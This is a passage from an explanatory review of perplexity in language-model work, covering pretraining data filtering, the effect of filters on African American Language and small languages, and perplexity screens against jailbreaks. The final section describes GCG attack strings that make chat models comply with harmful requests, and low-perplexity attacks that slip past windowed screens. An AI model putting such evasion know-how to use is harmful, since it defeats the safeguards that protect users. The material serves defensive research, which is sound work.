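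| OSCAR, 2.8B | 19.4 ± 0.5 | 20.1 |
| OSCAR, 4.2B | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 23.3 |

The unfiltered scores are means over five models, with standard errors. The filtered scores have no error estimate, so the small gains at 2.8 billion parameters could be chance. The gains at 4.2 billion are large enough to take seriously. The larger model improved even though the filtered C4 text came to only 44 billion tokens, so it had to go through that text almost twice instead of training on new text.

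Ankner and colleagues found that pruning helped only when training required no more than two passes through the unpruned corpus, or four through the half they kept. A developer working in a language with little text reaches this limit much sooner than one working in English.

The benefit of training on selected text shrinks as models get larger on Dolma but grows on C4 and OSCAR, so these results are not a safe basis for predicting the effect on a model a hundred times larger.

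### Perplexity against other filters

A developer who decides to filter still has to choose a method. The most controlled comparison comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a benchmark that fixes the model and the training recipe so that only the data varies. They started from web text that had passed a common set of rules, applied different filters, and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens from each result. CORE is an average over 22 tasks, again rescaled so that guessing scores 0:

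| Filter added to the rules | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keep pages that many other pages link to | 26.1 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep low-perplexity text | 29.0 |
| Quality classifier | 30.2 |

The best method, a small fastText classifier trained to tell chosen text from ordinary web text, added 2.7 points. Perplexity filtering added 1.5, which was more than prompting a language model to rate each page. Li and colleagues say that they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs, so the exact size of the classifier's 1.2-point lead over perplexity filtering is uncertain.

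The two filters also learned from different examples. The perplexity filter's reference model, with 154 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The classifier's positive examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. In a later test with models of about 7 billion parameters, replacing these examples with Wikipedia pages lowered the classifier's CORE score from 41.0 to 35.7. That drop is more than four times the gap between the classifier and the perplexity filter, although the two tests used models of different sizes. The comparison between the filters is good evidence for using that classifier, but it doesn't show whether a classifier would beat perplexity if both learned from the same text.

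By 2026, researchers were using perplexity filtering as an established baseline for new methods to beat. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, built an AI agent that writes data-selection programs, tests them on a small model and revises them. They compared its programs with older filters on ClimbMix, a corpus of 400 billion tokens whose developers had already grouped, scored and reweighted its documents. Each method selected about 2.6 per cent of the documents. The perplexity filter used a reference model with half a billion parameters and kept the middle band, as Ankner and colleagues recommend for filtered corpora. The CORE scores, as percentages, were:

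| Model size | Random selection | Middle perplexity band | Quality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 10.41 | 9.33 | 10.43 |
| 286M | 14.03 | 14.49 | 13.62 |
| 537M | 20.53 | 19.26 | 20.06 |
| 897M | 23.64 | 22.76 | 22.45 |
| 1.3B | 26.09 | 25.35 | 24.70 |

Perplexity filtering did worse than random selection at four of the five sizes. Many of the gaps are close to the variation between the three runs behind each score, so the results suggest that the filter brought no reliable benefit. The classifier, which Meng and colleagues adapted from *DataComp-LM*, also did no better than random selection, and at the two largest sizes it scored below the perplexity filter.

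Both filters also raised validation loss at every size. The validation text came from unfiltered ClimbMix, so this partly reflects the bias towards unpruned models. The CORE results do not have that bias, and they suggest that a filter has little left to remove once other methods have improved a corpus. Strict filtering of such a corpus may do harm by narrowing the range of text.

The agent did find perplexity useful in combination with other information. In the search guided by validation loss, 599 of its 600 programs used perplexity, and none relied on a single feature. The best program gave low perplexity more weight when a document's wording was also varied, which kept repetitive pages from scoring well. It also filled a third of the budget at random. Meng and colleagues report that this program achieved lower validation loss than every baseline at the smallest size, but its gains on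 CORE were not statistically significant.

### Perplexity and useful code

For code, a 2026 study found almost no relation between perplexity and usefulness. Xing, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of code. They then took 20,000 new samples in ten programming languages and measured the influence of each one:

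influence(x) = L(before) − L(after)

Here L is the model's loss on correct solutions to a set of programming problems, measured before and after one training step on sample x. A positive influence means the step lowered this loss.

The measure is noisy for any one sample, but it picks out useful data. When Xing and colleagues continued training a model on the half of the samples with the highest influence, it generally did better than one trained on the other half.

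They next grouped the samples by perplexity, scored by the same model, and computed each group's average influence. Most of the averages lay between −0.0004 and 0, with no consistent trend. On several tasks, samples with mid-range perplexity were the least useful. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, influence first rose with perplexity and then fell. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, it rose steadily. A perplexity filter tuned to one of these tasks would work poorly for another.

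This analysis compares scores rather than models trained on different perplexity bands, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on web text. Small differences in average influence could also add up over billions of samples. Even so, the analysis gives developers no reason to expect a band chosen for prose to work for code.

### Why no band is best everywhere

A closeness filter and difficulty pruning put different text in the low-perplexity band. This helps explain why training on that band gave the worst results for Ankner and colleagues but good results in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that, at 4.2 billion parameters, the quarter of C4 closest to Wikipedia gave the best score, 25.3, compared with 24.0 for the middle half.

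This explanation is incomplete, because Marion and colleagues also tried a reference model trained on Wikipedia and still got their best results from the middle band. The Wikipedia model's best selection beat the Common Crawl model's best by 0.69 per cent. But they used neural reference models instead of n-gram models, and they judged the results by test perplexity on web text, which penalises a selection that resembles an encyclopedia.

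The mix of sources in the corpus also matters. General web scrapes make up about 16 per cent of the Pile, which also contains code, scientific papers, legal text and other collections. About 81 per cent of Dolma comes from Common Crawl. When Ankner and colleagues plotted the logarithm of perplexity, Dolma had a single symmetrical peak and the Pile had several peaks. This suggests that perplexity partly separates different kinds of document in the Pile, but mostly distinguishes among web pages in Dolma.

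Keeping the high-perplexity band nearly doubled the share of two web collections in the Pile. It cut the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles, by at least two thirds. Some of the gain on the Pile may therefore come from a larger share of general web text, which suits tests of general knowledge and everyday English, rather than from choosing better documents within each source. Separating the two effects would require comparing the pruned corpus with a random selection that has the same mix of sources.

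Which text helps a model most also changes during training. Xing and colleagues scored the influence of the same code samples at different stages. The scores after 20 billion tokens had a correlation of only 0.26 with those after 100 billion. By 80 billion tokens the correlation with the 100-billion scores was 0.69, so the ranking had begun to settle. A filter that scores the text once, before training, cannot account for these changes.

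Ankner and colleagues offer no theory that predicts the right band for a new corpus, but they show that the best band for a 1-billion-parameter model also helped a model three times as large. A developer can therefore test the bands on small models first, at a fraction of the cost of the final training run, as long as the tests cover the tasks the final model is meant for.

### What benchmark averages leave out

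An average can rise while a particular ability gets worse. Ankner and colleagues group their tasks into five categories, which count equally. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the scores were:

| Category | Pile, all | Pile, high band | Dolma, all | Dolma, middle band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 21.82 | 25.80 | 23.56 | 24.19 |
| Common sense | 13.09 | 16.24 | 14.29 | 16.48 |
| Language understanding | 39.08 | 43.32 | 39.57 | 41.80 |
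| Symbolic problem solving | 4.88 | 2.91 | 4.40 | 3.30 |
| Reading comprehension | 14.28 | 15.07 | 14.20 | 13.19 |

Scores on symbolic problem solving, which includes arithmetic, logic and algorithms, fell by 40 per cent on the Pile and 25 per cent on Dolma. They also fell slightly in both comparisons at 1 billion parameters. These models were already close to guessing on such tasks, so the percentages exaggerate the practical loss. But scores fell in all four comparisons, and on the Pile a drop would be expected because the filter removed so much code and scientific writing. The category makes up a fifth of the average, so the drop on the Pile lowered the overall score by only 0.4 points, which gains in other categories offset.

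The closeness filter in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which kept the quarter of the text most like Wikipedia, raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but lowered them on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. Both changes appeared in all four combinations of corpus and model size. The largest drop on PIQA was from 47.9 to 43.4, for the smaller model on C4. Both changes make sense, because an encyclopedia explains why water boils but contains little about how to clean a pan. The average score, which combines these changes, rose modestly.

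The tests also leave out most of what people ask a model to write. In the multiple-choice tasks that Ankner and colleagues used, the evaluation program adds each option to the question, computes the perplexity of the result and counts the option with the lowest value as the model's choice. Because the model never composes an answer, it could do well on these tasks and still write poor letters, stories or programs. None of the 33 tasks requires working code, although code was among the text that pruning removed most heavily from the Pile. Ankner and colleagues call for tests in the areas that lost the most text.

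Li and colleagues name fairness, multilingual ability and safety as areas that *DataComp-LM* should cover better. They also say that models trained on their filtered web text did less well on code and mathematics. To address this weakness, they added separate collections of code and mathematical writing to the filtered text before training their final 7-billion-parameter model.

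## Which dialects and registers are lost from the training data?

Wenzek and colleagues found valid text in CCNet's tail, the third of pages least like Wikipedia, including blog comments that read like speech and specialist forums with their own jargon. They do not say how much of the tail was valid text. Otherwise, the ranking mostly worked as one would hope. Journalism and other well-written pages were in the head, and some pages of bare keywords had high perplexity.

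Speech-like comments and forum jargon are registers, which are ways of using language tied to a setting, while a dialect belongs to a group of speakers. A filter that removes speech-like comments can also remove much of a dialect's written record, because people who speak the dialect at home may write it only in comments, chat and lyrics, and use the standard variety for anything more formal.

### How unfamiliar language raises perplexity

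A dialect or register can differ from the reference corpus in spelling, grammar, vocabulary and topic. An unfamiliar spelling also affects the next four predictions, because CCNet's reference models predict each token from the previous four. The model has probably never seen those contexts and has to fall back on shorter ones, which usually makes its predictions worse.

A 20-token comment that averages 6 bits per token has a perplexity of 64. If the writer spells one word as it sounds, that token might take 8 more bits and each of the next four tokens 1 more bit. Those 12 extra bits raise the average to 6.6 bits and the perplexity to 97. Three such words, spaced so that their effects do not overlap, would raise the perplexity to 223.

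Grammar can have a large effect even when every word is common. African American Language (AAL) allows a speaker to leave out a form of "be", as in "he at home". A model trained on Wikipedia might give these bits:

| | he | is | at | home | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he is at home" | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4.25 | 19 |
| "he at home" | 6 | – | 9 | 4 | 6.33 | 81 |

The total rises only from 17 bits to 19, but perplexity more than quadruples, mostly because dropping "is" removes a predictable token that had kept the average down. Other AAL constructions, such as "he be driving", which describes a habitual action, put common words in an order that is rare in an encyclopedia.

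Rare words can raise perplexity in both dialect and jargon. The dialect word "finna" may be as rare in the reference corpus as the name of an engine part. Topic also affects perplexity, even in standard English, because a page of dress sizes and fabric names contains few of the word sequences found in encyclopedia articles.

Perplexity combines all these effects into one average, so the score alone does not indicate its cause. A perplexity of 223 may come from dialect, text about a hobby or a badly extracted page.

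### African American Language in open corpora

A dialect can be rare in a training corpus because the original crawl contained little of it or because filters removed it. It can also seem rarer or more common than it is because the software researchers use to find it makes mistakes. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on all three possibilities for African American Language (AAL).

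They searched 12 mostly English corpora that are open to the public. Since nobody can read billions of documents, they used a dialect detector, a classifier that other researchers had built from tweets in 2016. It estimates how well a text matches the language of African Americans and of several other groups. Deas and colleagues counted a document as AAL if that was the detector's most probable category. Some of the results were:

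| Corpus | Share of documents classed as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-V1 | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-V2 | 0.18% |

The first and last rows are the extremes, apart from FineWeb-Edu, whose share was 0.0009 per cent. Its developers restricted it to educational text, and Deas and colleagues included it as a baseline. The researchers searched only a sample of the largest corpora, and the figure for RedPajama-V2 has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points.

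Deas and colleagues describe AAL as underrepresented in every corpus relative to the US population. This comparison is imperfect because the corpora include text from many countries and AAL speakers also write in other varieties. But the shares of AAL are so small that a fairer comparison probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

RedPajama-V2 went through relatively little filtering and has the highest share of AAL, which suggests that filters remove AAL, but the corpora also draw on different sources, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of filtering. C4 allows a cleaner comparison because it exists with and without a block list that removes every document containing certain words. The block list cut the total number of documents by about 8 per cent, from 395 million to 365 million, and the number classed as AAL by 37 per cent, from 447,032 to 280,604.

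A block list doesn't use perplexity, but the comparison shows how unevenly a single cleaning step can affect dialects. The block list also changed which kind of AAL remained. Before it was applied, the missing "be" was the grammatical feature Deas and colleagues detected most often, and afterwards it was far less common. They suggest that such a change may affect speakers differently by region and class.

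Other features were scarce in C4 with or without the block list. For example, plurals without an "-s" are fairly common among both urban and rural AAL speakers but were extremely rare in both versions. The block list cannot explain their rarity, although an earlier cleaning step might.

AAL would be rare in these corpora even if filters kept it at the same rate as other text. The detector classes 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-V2 as AAL, and such a filter would leave that share unchanged. A filter that kept AAL documents at half the rate of the rest would roughly halve this already small share, to about 0.09 per cent.

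### What the dialect detector finds

To check the detector, Deas and colleagues recruited three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics or language technology. They judged 1,054 texts from C4, all of which the detector had given an AAL probability of at least 0.5. The annotators marked whether each text contained identifiable features of AAL:

| Detector's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Judged to contain AAL features |
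|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector was wrong more often than right in every row, and it was wrong most often where its probability was highest. Many of the mistaken documents were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The detector probably did worst at high probabilities because such a list can consist entirely of words it associates with AAL, whereas a real sentence also contains neutral words like "the" and "of".

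About 42 per cent of these texts contained AAL features, weighted by the number of documents in each row. In the version of C4 with the block list applied, the annotators thought 51 per cent of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating AAL on social media. These figures suggest that only about one in five of the high-scoring documents was AAL that sounded native to the annotators.

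Song lyrics account for part of the rest. About 12 per cent of the documents classed as AAL in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are an important register of AAL, but a model cannot learn from them how an AAL speaker would phrase a question about a tax form.

The true share of AAL in these corpora may therefore be well below the published one. It could also be higher, because the detector was trained on tweets and may miss an AAL passage inside a long document written mostly in another variety. The annotators' sample is too narrow to show which is true. It comes only from the C4 documents with probabilities of at least 0.5, about 60,000 of the 280,604 classed as AAL, and includes none that the detector did not class as AAL.

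### Sixteen filters on AAL and mainstream text

Deas and colleagues also tested removal directly by running 16 automated filters on documents from RedPajama-V2. Most were quality classifiers, and the others included language identification, toxicity classifiers and large language models that rate each text. One was a perplexity filter that used an n-gram model of Wikipedia. Half of the documents had an AAL probability of at least 0.8, and the other half had a probability of at least 0.8 for White Mainstream English (WME), the variety common in news and on Wikipedia.

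The filters produce scores on different scales, so Deas and colleagues converted each one to standard deviations from its own average:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The sign for perplexity was reversed so that a higher z always meant the filter was more likely to keep the text. Thirteen of the 16 filters were more likely to remove documents in African American Language than documents in White Mainstream English.

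That count does not show how the perplexity filter behaved. The filter could be among the 13 or could be the third exception, because Deas and colleagues name only two of the three exceptions and do not single out the perplexity filter in their discussion. The two they name are quality classifiers that learned from Wikipedia as an example of good text. Both favoured AAL, though one would expect a classifier that looks for text like Wikipedia to penalise it, so a guess about the perplexity filter would be unreliable.

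The documents classed as AAL were also about 35 per cent shorter on average. Perplexity generally falls as texts get longer, so their length alone could raise their perplexity. The detector's errors are a bigger problem. In C4, annotators found AAL features in fewer than a third of the texts that it scored at 0.8 or more. If RedPajama-V2 is similar, most of the documents classed as AAL in this test contained no AAL.

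An error of this kind can create the appearance of bias. Imagine a crawl of a million pages, of which 500 contain AAL. The detector flags half of them, along with 500 keyword lists. A filter then removes 10 per cent of the ordinary pages, 10 per cent of the AAL pages and 80 per cent of the keyword lists:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that contain AAL | 500 (0.050%) | 450 (0.050%) |
| AAL pages that the detector flags | 250 | 225 |
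| Keyword lists that the detector flags | 500 | 100 |
| Share of AAL according to the detector | 0.075% | 0.036% |

The detector's figure halves even though the filter treated AAL the same as other text. The detector could also understate the loss if a filter removed most of the real AAL but kept the keyword lists. A sound test would need texts that AAL speakers had checked by hand, matched by length and topic with WME texts.

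Deas and colleagues compared average scores and did not apply each filter's cut-off, so the test does not give removal rates. The rates depend heavily on how strict the developer is. Suppose that the scores of two groups of documents follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower:

| Cut-off | Kept from the first group | Kept from the second group | Second rate divided by first |
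|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the worst tenth of the first group | 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| Removes the worst half of the first group | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| Keeps only the best tenth of the first group | 10% | 3.7% | 0.37 |

If the second group is a small part of the corpus, its share shrinks by roughly the ratio in the last column. It loses about an eighth of its share at the lenient cut-off and almost two-thirds at the strictest. The same bias in the scores can therefore have a minor effect in a pipeline that removes a tenth of the web and a severe effect in one that keeps only a tenth.

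A second experiment relied less on the detector. Deas and colleagues ran the filters on hip hop lyrics, tweets classed as AAL, and transcripts from CORAAL, a collection of recorded conversations with AAL speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the other two sources, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics.

Length cannot explain the poor scores of the lyrics, which were more than twenty times as long as the tweets. Spelling and vocabulary are more plausible explanations. Transcripts generally keep standard spelling while preserving the speaker's grammar, and they lack many of the words typical of lyrics and social media. This suggests that most of the filters react more strongly to AAL's spelling and vocabulary than to its grammar.

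The experiment had no transcripts of WME speakers for comparison, so the result does not show that filters treat AAL conversation fairly. Deas and colleagues also point out that transcripts like these are not widely available online, so a filter that prefers them keeps very little text. They conclude that the choice of sources may affect the representation of AAL more than the choice of filter does.

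### Web authors and CCNet's perplexity filter

The most direct evidence about a perplexity filter comes from *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), which used CCNet's own English model. The study collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creator, such as "about me" or "about us", and extracted the site's topic and the creator's occupation and country from that page. It then scored another random page from each site with ten filters. Only one used perplexity, while the others were four quality classifiers, four filters that identified English text, and a set of rules.

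Lucy and colleagues tested two cut-offs for most of the filters, one that kept only the best-scoring tenth of pages and one that removed only the worst-scoring tenth. A filter that ignored topic would keep or remove 10 per cent of every topic. The perplexity filter gave these extremes:

| Topic | Kept under the strict cut-off | Topic | Removed under the lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 24% | Fashion | 24% |
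| Research and universities | 20% | Online shops | 23% |
| Churches | 19% | Equipment and production | 21% |
| Music | 18% | Consumer products | 21% |
| Film | 17% | Furniture and jewellery | 20% |

Much of what the filter removed may be no great loss. Lucy and colleagues read a sample of pages from topics that scored badly across the filters and found lists of product names and specifications, often from pages that had probably relied on pictures.

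Under the strict cut-off, the perplexity filter kept 12 per cent of individuals' pages and 9 per cent of organisations' pages. Individuals scored significantly better within 94 per cent of the topics, the highest figure for any of the filters scored this way. The researchers had expected organisations to score better, since organisations can pay editors and individuals write more colloquially. But organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and to contain more "words" without letters. An informal blog made of full sentences can be closer to Wikipedia than a professional catalogue, so informality alone does not put a page in the tail.

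Occupation had a small effect. Pages by people in better-paid and more prestigious occupations scored better on perplexity, with correlations of 0.21 for pay and 0.22 for prestige. All five model-based quality filters gave better scores to pages from more prestigious occupations, but only the perplexity filter's scores were significantly correlated with pay. Each correlation accounts for less than 5 per cent of the differences between occupations, and neither separates the effect of status from that of subject matter. The perplexity filter kept 30 per cent of law clerks' pages under the strict cut-off and removed 17 per cent of jewellery designers' pages under the lenient one, as one would expect from the topics it favours.

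Lucy and colleagues used a regression to estimate the separate effects of topic, length, region and type of author, holding the others constant. Pages from Asia scored 0.10 standard deviations worse than otherwise similar pages from Africa, and pages from Europe scored 0.06 better. Whether the author's country was one of the main English-speaking ones made no significant difference. Topic mattered more, with a gap of 0.50 standard deviations between law and online shops, the same as in the worked example above. Together, the factors explained about 8 per cent of the variation in perplexity.

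*AboutMe* does not show what happens to AAL or any other dialect. Lucy and colleagues chose not to study race, which few people state on such pages and software would have had to guess. They also scored only pages that had passed an English-language test, so pages in varieties the test did not recognise as English were already missing.

The study suggests an explanation for the two Wikipedia-based classifiers that favoured AAL documents. Under the strict cut-off, a Wikipedia classifier kept 21 per cent of the pages about music, about twice the overall rate. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, and many of the documents that the dialect detector mistook for AAL were lists of musicians' names. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the result without any preference for the dialect.

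### School newspapers and a quality classifier

An earlier study of school newspapers is only sometimes relevant to perplexity. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality classifier that OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3. The classifier learned to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from a random sample of Common Crawl. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 high school newspapers in the United States, and matched each school with census data for its area.

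Articles from larger schools and from urban, wealthier and better-educated areas were more likely to count as high quality. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Gururangan and colleagues also found that the scores did not match other measures of quality, such as factuality ratings for news sources and literary awards.

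These findings about the classifier may not apply to CCNet's perplexity filter, although both treat Wikipedia as good text. *AboutMe* ranked 50 topics by their average score under each filter. The perplexity ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with that of a classifier trained on Wikipedia, but 0.86 with that of fastText, the program CCNet uses to identify languages.

The difference probably comes from what each model learns. A classifier is trained on both good and ordinary text and learns which words separate them, so a few words such as "album" or "senator" can raise a page's score considerably. A perplexity model is trained only on the good text and predicts every token, so it penalises a page for any string to which it assigns low probability, including product codes and foreign names. Such strings also lower the page's English score from a language identifier.

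The newspaper study is therefore good evidence that a standard quality filter can favour writing from wealthier places. It gives a reason to test whether perplexity filters do the same, but nobody appears to have run one on the same articles. The study also shows how much a classifier's preferences depend on the competing text. First-person writing scored lower among student articles, where the alternative was more formal journalism, but on the wider web, where the alternative was often a product page, the same kind of classifier favoured individuals over organisations.

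### Small languages and regional varieties

For a small language, the reference corpus may be the weak point. Wenzek and colleagues trained their English model on 534M of Wikipedia text and their Gujarati model on 12M. If these are counts of words, a phrase used once in every 50 million words would occur about ten times in the English corpus and most likely not at all in the Gujarati one. A Gujarati page can therefore have high perplexity only because Wikipedia in Gujarati doesn't cover its subject.

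CCNet sets a separate cut-off for each language, which avoids penalising Gujarati as a whole but does not improve the ranking of Gujarati pages. When the reference corpus is small, that ranking depends heavily on which subjects a few editors happened to write about. Gururangan and colleagues point out that even on English Wikipedia, a small number of people write most of the content and few editors come from rural areas.

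Mistakes in the ranking also matter more when a language has little text. In the February 2019 snapshot, CCNet extracted 190 megabytes of Gujarati, compared with 88 megabytes in the Gujarati Wikipedia. Discarding the tail would remove roughly 60 megabytes, about two-thirds the size of that Wikipedia. English would still have hundreds of billions of tokens without its tail.

The selected text can still be useful. In the comparison of BERT models trained on Wikipedia and on CCNet's head, the Urdu Wikipedia model scored 57.3 per cent, about the same as a model with no pretraining, while the model trained on web text scored 64.3 per cent. Urdu Wikipedia was the standard for selecting that web text, although it was too small to train a useful neural model itself. But the gain may come from the larger amount of text rather than the ranking.

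CCNet has no perplexity model for 126 languages, so developers who want to filter text in any of them need another method or a new reference corpus.

Regional varieties have less protection than small languages because they share a label with a larger variety. CCNet never compares Gujarati with English, but it judges a page in AAL or Nigerian English by the English model and cut-off. The pipeline could treat such varieties separately only if its language identifier could recognise them. Even the dialect detector that Deas and colleagues used sometimes confused varieties, in one case classing a text in Hawai'ian Creole as AAL.

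Language identification and perplexity scoring can both count against pages that mix languages. Lucy and colleagues found that regions whose pages had more paragraphs labeled non-English had lower English scores. Some of those paragraphs were translations or switches between languages, and others were English text that the identifier misclassified because of local names. CCNet may discard such a page because no single language scores high enough. If the page is kept as English, the English perplexity model will assign very low probability to any Chinese or Spanish paragraphs.

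Totals for a whole language can hide these losses. If a regional variety made up 1 per cent of English pages and nearly all of its pages fell in the tail, discarding the tail would remove almost the entire variety. The developer would still see two-thirds of English pages kept, as planned.

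## How does a perplexity screen on inputs work, and what does it catch?

Operators of deployed models use perplexity mainly to look for optimised attack strings. A screen scores each user message or retrieved document with a reference model and flags the text if the score exceeds a cut-off. How much it catches depends on whether it scores the whole text or short stretches, how the operator set the cut-off, and whether the attack is readable.

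### Why optimised attack strings are improbable

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but adding certain strings of tokens to a request can make a model answer it anyway. Attackers find these strings with programs that change tokens and keep the changes that make the answer they want more likely. The best known of these programs, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. Its basic search doesn't favor grammatical or meaningful text, so its output is usually a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and unrelated words.

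A simple bound shows why a jumble scores so high. Suppose a program picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. A reference model's probabilities for the next token add up to 1, so the model can give some tokens more than 1/V only by giving others less. The average cost of a random token is therefore at least log₂ V bits:

(1/V) · Σ −log₂ p(t) ≥ log₂ V

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so a random token has an average surprisal of at least 15.6 bits, and a long random string has a perplexity of about 50,000 or more. Optimised strings are not uniformly random and have lower perplexity, but still far higher than ordinary prose. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GCG to generate 1,407 prompts, each a harmful request followed by a string, and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90 per cent had a perplexity above 1,000.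 The only prompts below 200 still had the row of exclamation marks that the search starts with, so Alon and Kamfonas did not count them as real attacks. Most of these scored below 18, because a repeated mark is easy to predict.

### Whole-prompt and windowed screens

A whole-prompt screen computes one perplexity for the entire text. A windowed screen divides the text into stretches of w tokens, computes the perplexity of each, and uses the highest. Each screen has its own cut-off:

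- Whole-prompt: flag x if PPL(x) > T
- Windowed: flag x if the highest PPL of any window in x > T_w

The windowed screen costs almost nothing extra, because it averages the same token scores over shorter stretches.

Suppose a message has 180 ordinary tokens with a surprisal of 3 bits each, followed by 20 odd tokens with a surprisal of 12 bits each. The ordinary tokens alone have a perplexity of 2³, or 8. The whole message has 540 + 240 = 780 bits over 200 tokens, an average of 3.9 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of about 15. Plenty of harmless messages also score 15, so a cut-off low enough to catch this one would flag them too. A window that covers only the odd tokens has a perplexity of 2¹², or 4,096.

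The advantage disappears as the window grows, because a longer window takes in more ordinary text:

| Window length | Highest possible window perplexity |
|---|---|
| 10 or 20 tokens | 4,096 |
| 40 tokens | 181 |
| 100 tokens | 28 |
| 200 tokens (whole prompt) | 15 |

These figures assume that a window is aligned as closely as possible with the odd stretch. If the windows do not overlap, a 20-token stretch may be split evenly between two 20-token windows, and then neither scores above 181. Windows of 10 tokens avoid this because at least one always lies wholly inside the stretch.

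Very short windows cause false alarms, since a single surname, typing error or order number can fill most of a window. Long harmless texts are also more likely to be flagged, because they have more windows and one high score is enough. If each harmless window had a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding the cut-off, independently of the others, a message of 20 windows would have a 10 per cent chance of being flagged, and a document of 200 windows would have a 63 per cent chance.

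Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, measured how much a windowed screen helps when whole-prompt perplexity can't separate attacks from harmless prompts. For each of six open models, they collected 1,012 attack prompts containing optimised strings, most of them from methods designed to keep the text fluent, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with a similar spread of perplexities. They used AUROC, the probability that a random attack prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Because of the matching, the whole-prompt screen scored only 0.46 to 0.51. The windowed screen scored 0.77 to 0.91 with the best window length for each model.

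Many of these strings therefore still had improbable stretches that the average over the whole prompt hid. But on Llama-2-7B, at the cut-offs that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, between 34 and 45 per cent of the prompts the windowed screen flagged were harmless, depending on window length. Half the prompts in the test were attacks, so that share would be much higher in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare.

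### Jain and colleagues' test of both screens

Most later work builds on a test by Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They protected five chat models of 6 or 7 billion parameters, using each model to measure the perplexity of its own inputs.

The cut-off was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain language. For the windowed screen, which used windows of 10 tokens, it was the highest score of any window in the collection. An AdvBench request could therefore trigger either screen only if an attacker had added something to it.

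The attack strings were 20 tokens long and were generated with GCG. Without a screen, they made the models Guanaco and Vicuna comply in 96 and 79 per cent of cases, respectively. The windowed screen caught every string on all five models. The whole-prompt screen did the same except on ChatGLM, where 1 per cent got through.

Jain and colleagues then ran ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models, through the same screens. On average, 93.7 per cent passed the whole-prompt screen and 91.1 per cent passed the windowed one. The false positive rates were:

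| Protected model | Whole-prompt screen | Windowed screen |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

With the cut-off set by the same rule, the windowed screen stopped 2.5 per cent of harmless instructions for one model and 16 per cent for another, so an operator cannot assume that its own rate will match the average.

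Jain and colleagues thought that dropping about one harmless query in ten was untenable. They suggested that an operator should instead check flagged prompts further, or use the flags to help identify malicious users. They also tested a defence in which a second model paraphrases the prompt, which tends to destroy an attack string but leaves an ordinary question mostly intact. If flagged prompts were paraphrased instead of dropped, a user whose harmless message triggered the screen would still get an answer.

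Further checks are especially useful because attacks are rare. If one message in 1,000 contains an optimised string and the windowed screen catches every one, a false positive rate of 8.9 per cent means it would also flag about 89 harmless messages for each attack. Blocking every flagged message would mostly block messages from ordinary users, but it may be practical to run a slower, more accurate check on the 9 per cent of traffic that is flagged.

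The near-total detection applies to attackers who don't try to evade the screen. Jain and colleagues also tested a search designed to keep perplexity low. When it produced strings that nearly always passed the whole-prompt screen, the windowed screen still caught about 80 per cent of them, and they worked no better than the plain harmful request. With shorter strings, up to about a third passed the windowed screen. The researchers attributed the attackers' difficulty to the search methods available in 2023 and left open whether better ones would follow. Better methods have since appeared, and the attack prompts that Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected include several examples.

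### How the cut-off changes the result

When the cut-off equals the highest score in a collection of prompts, one unusual prompt determines it. If that prompt scores 900 instead of 300, the cut-off triples and many more attack strings pass.

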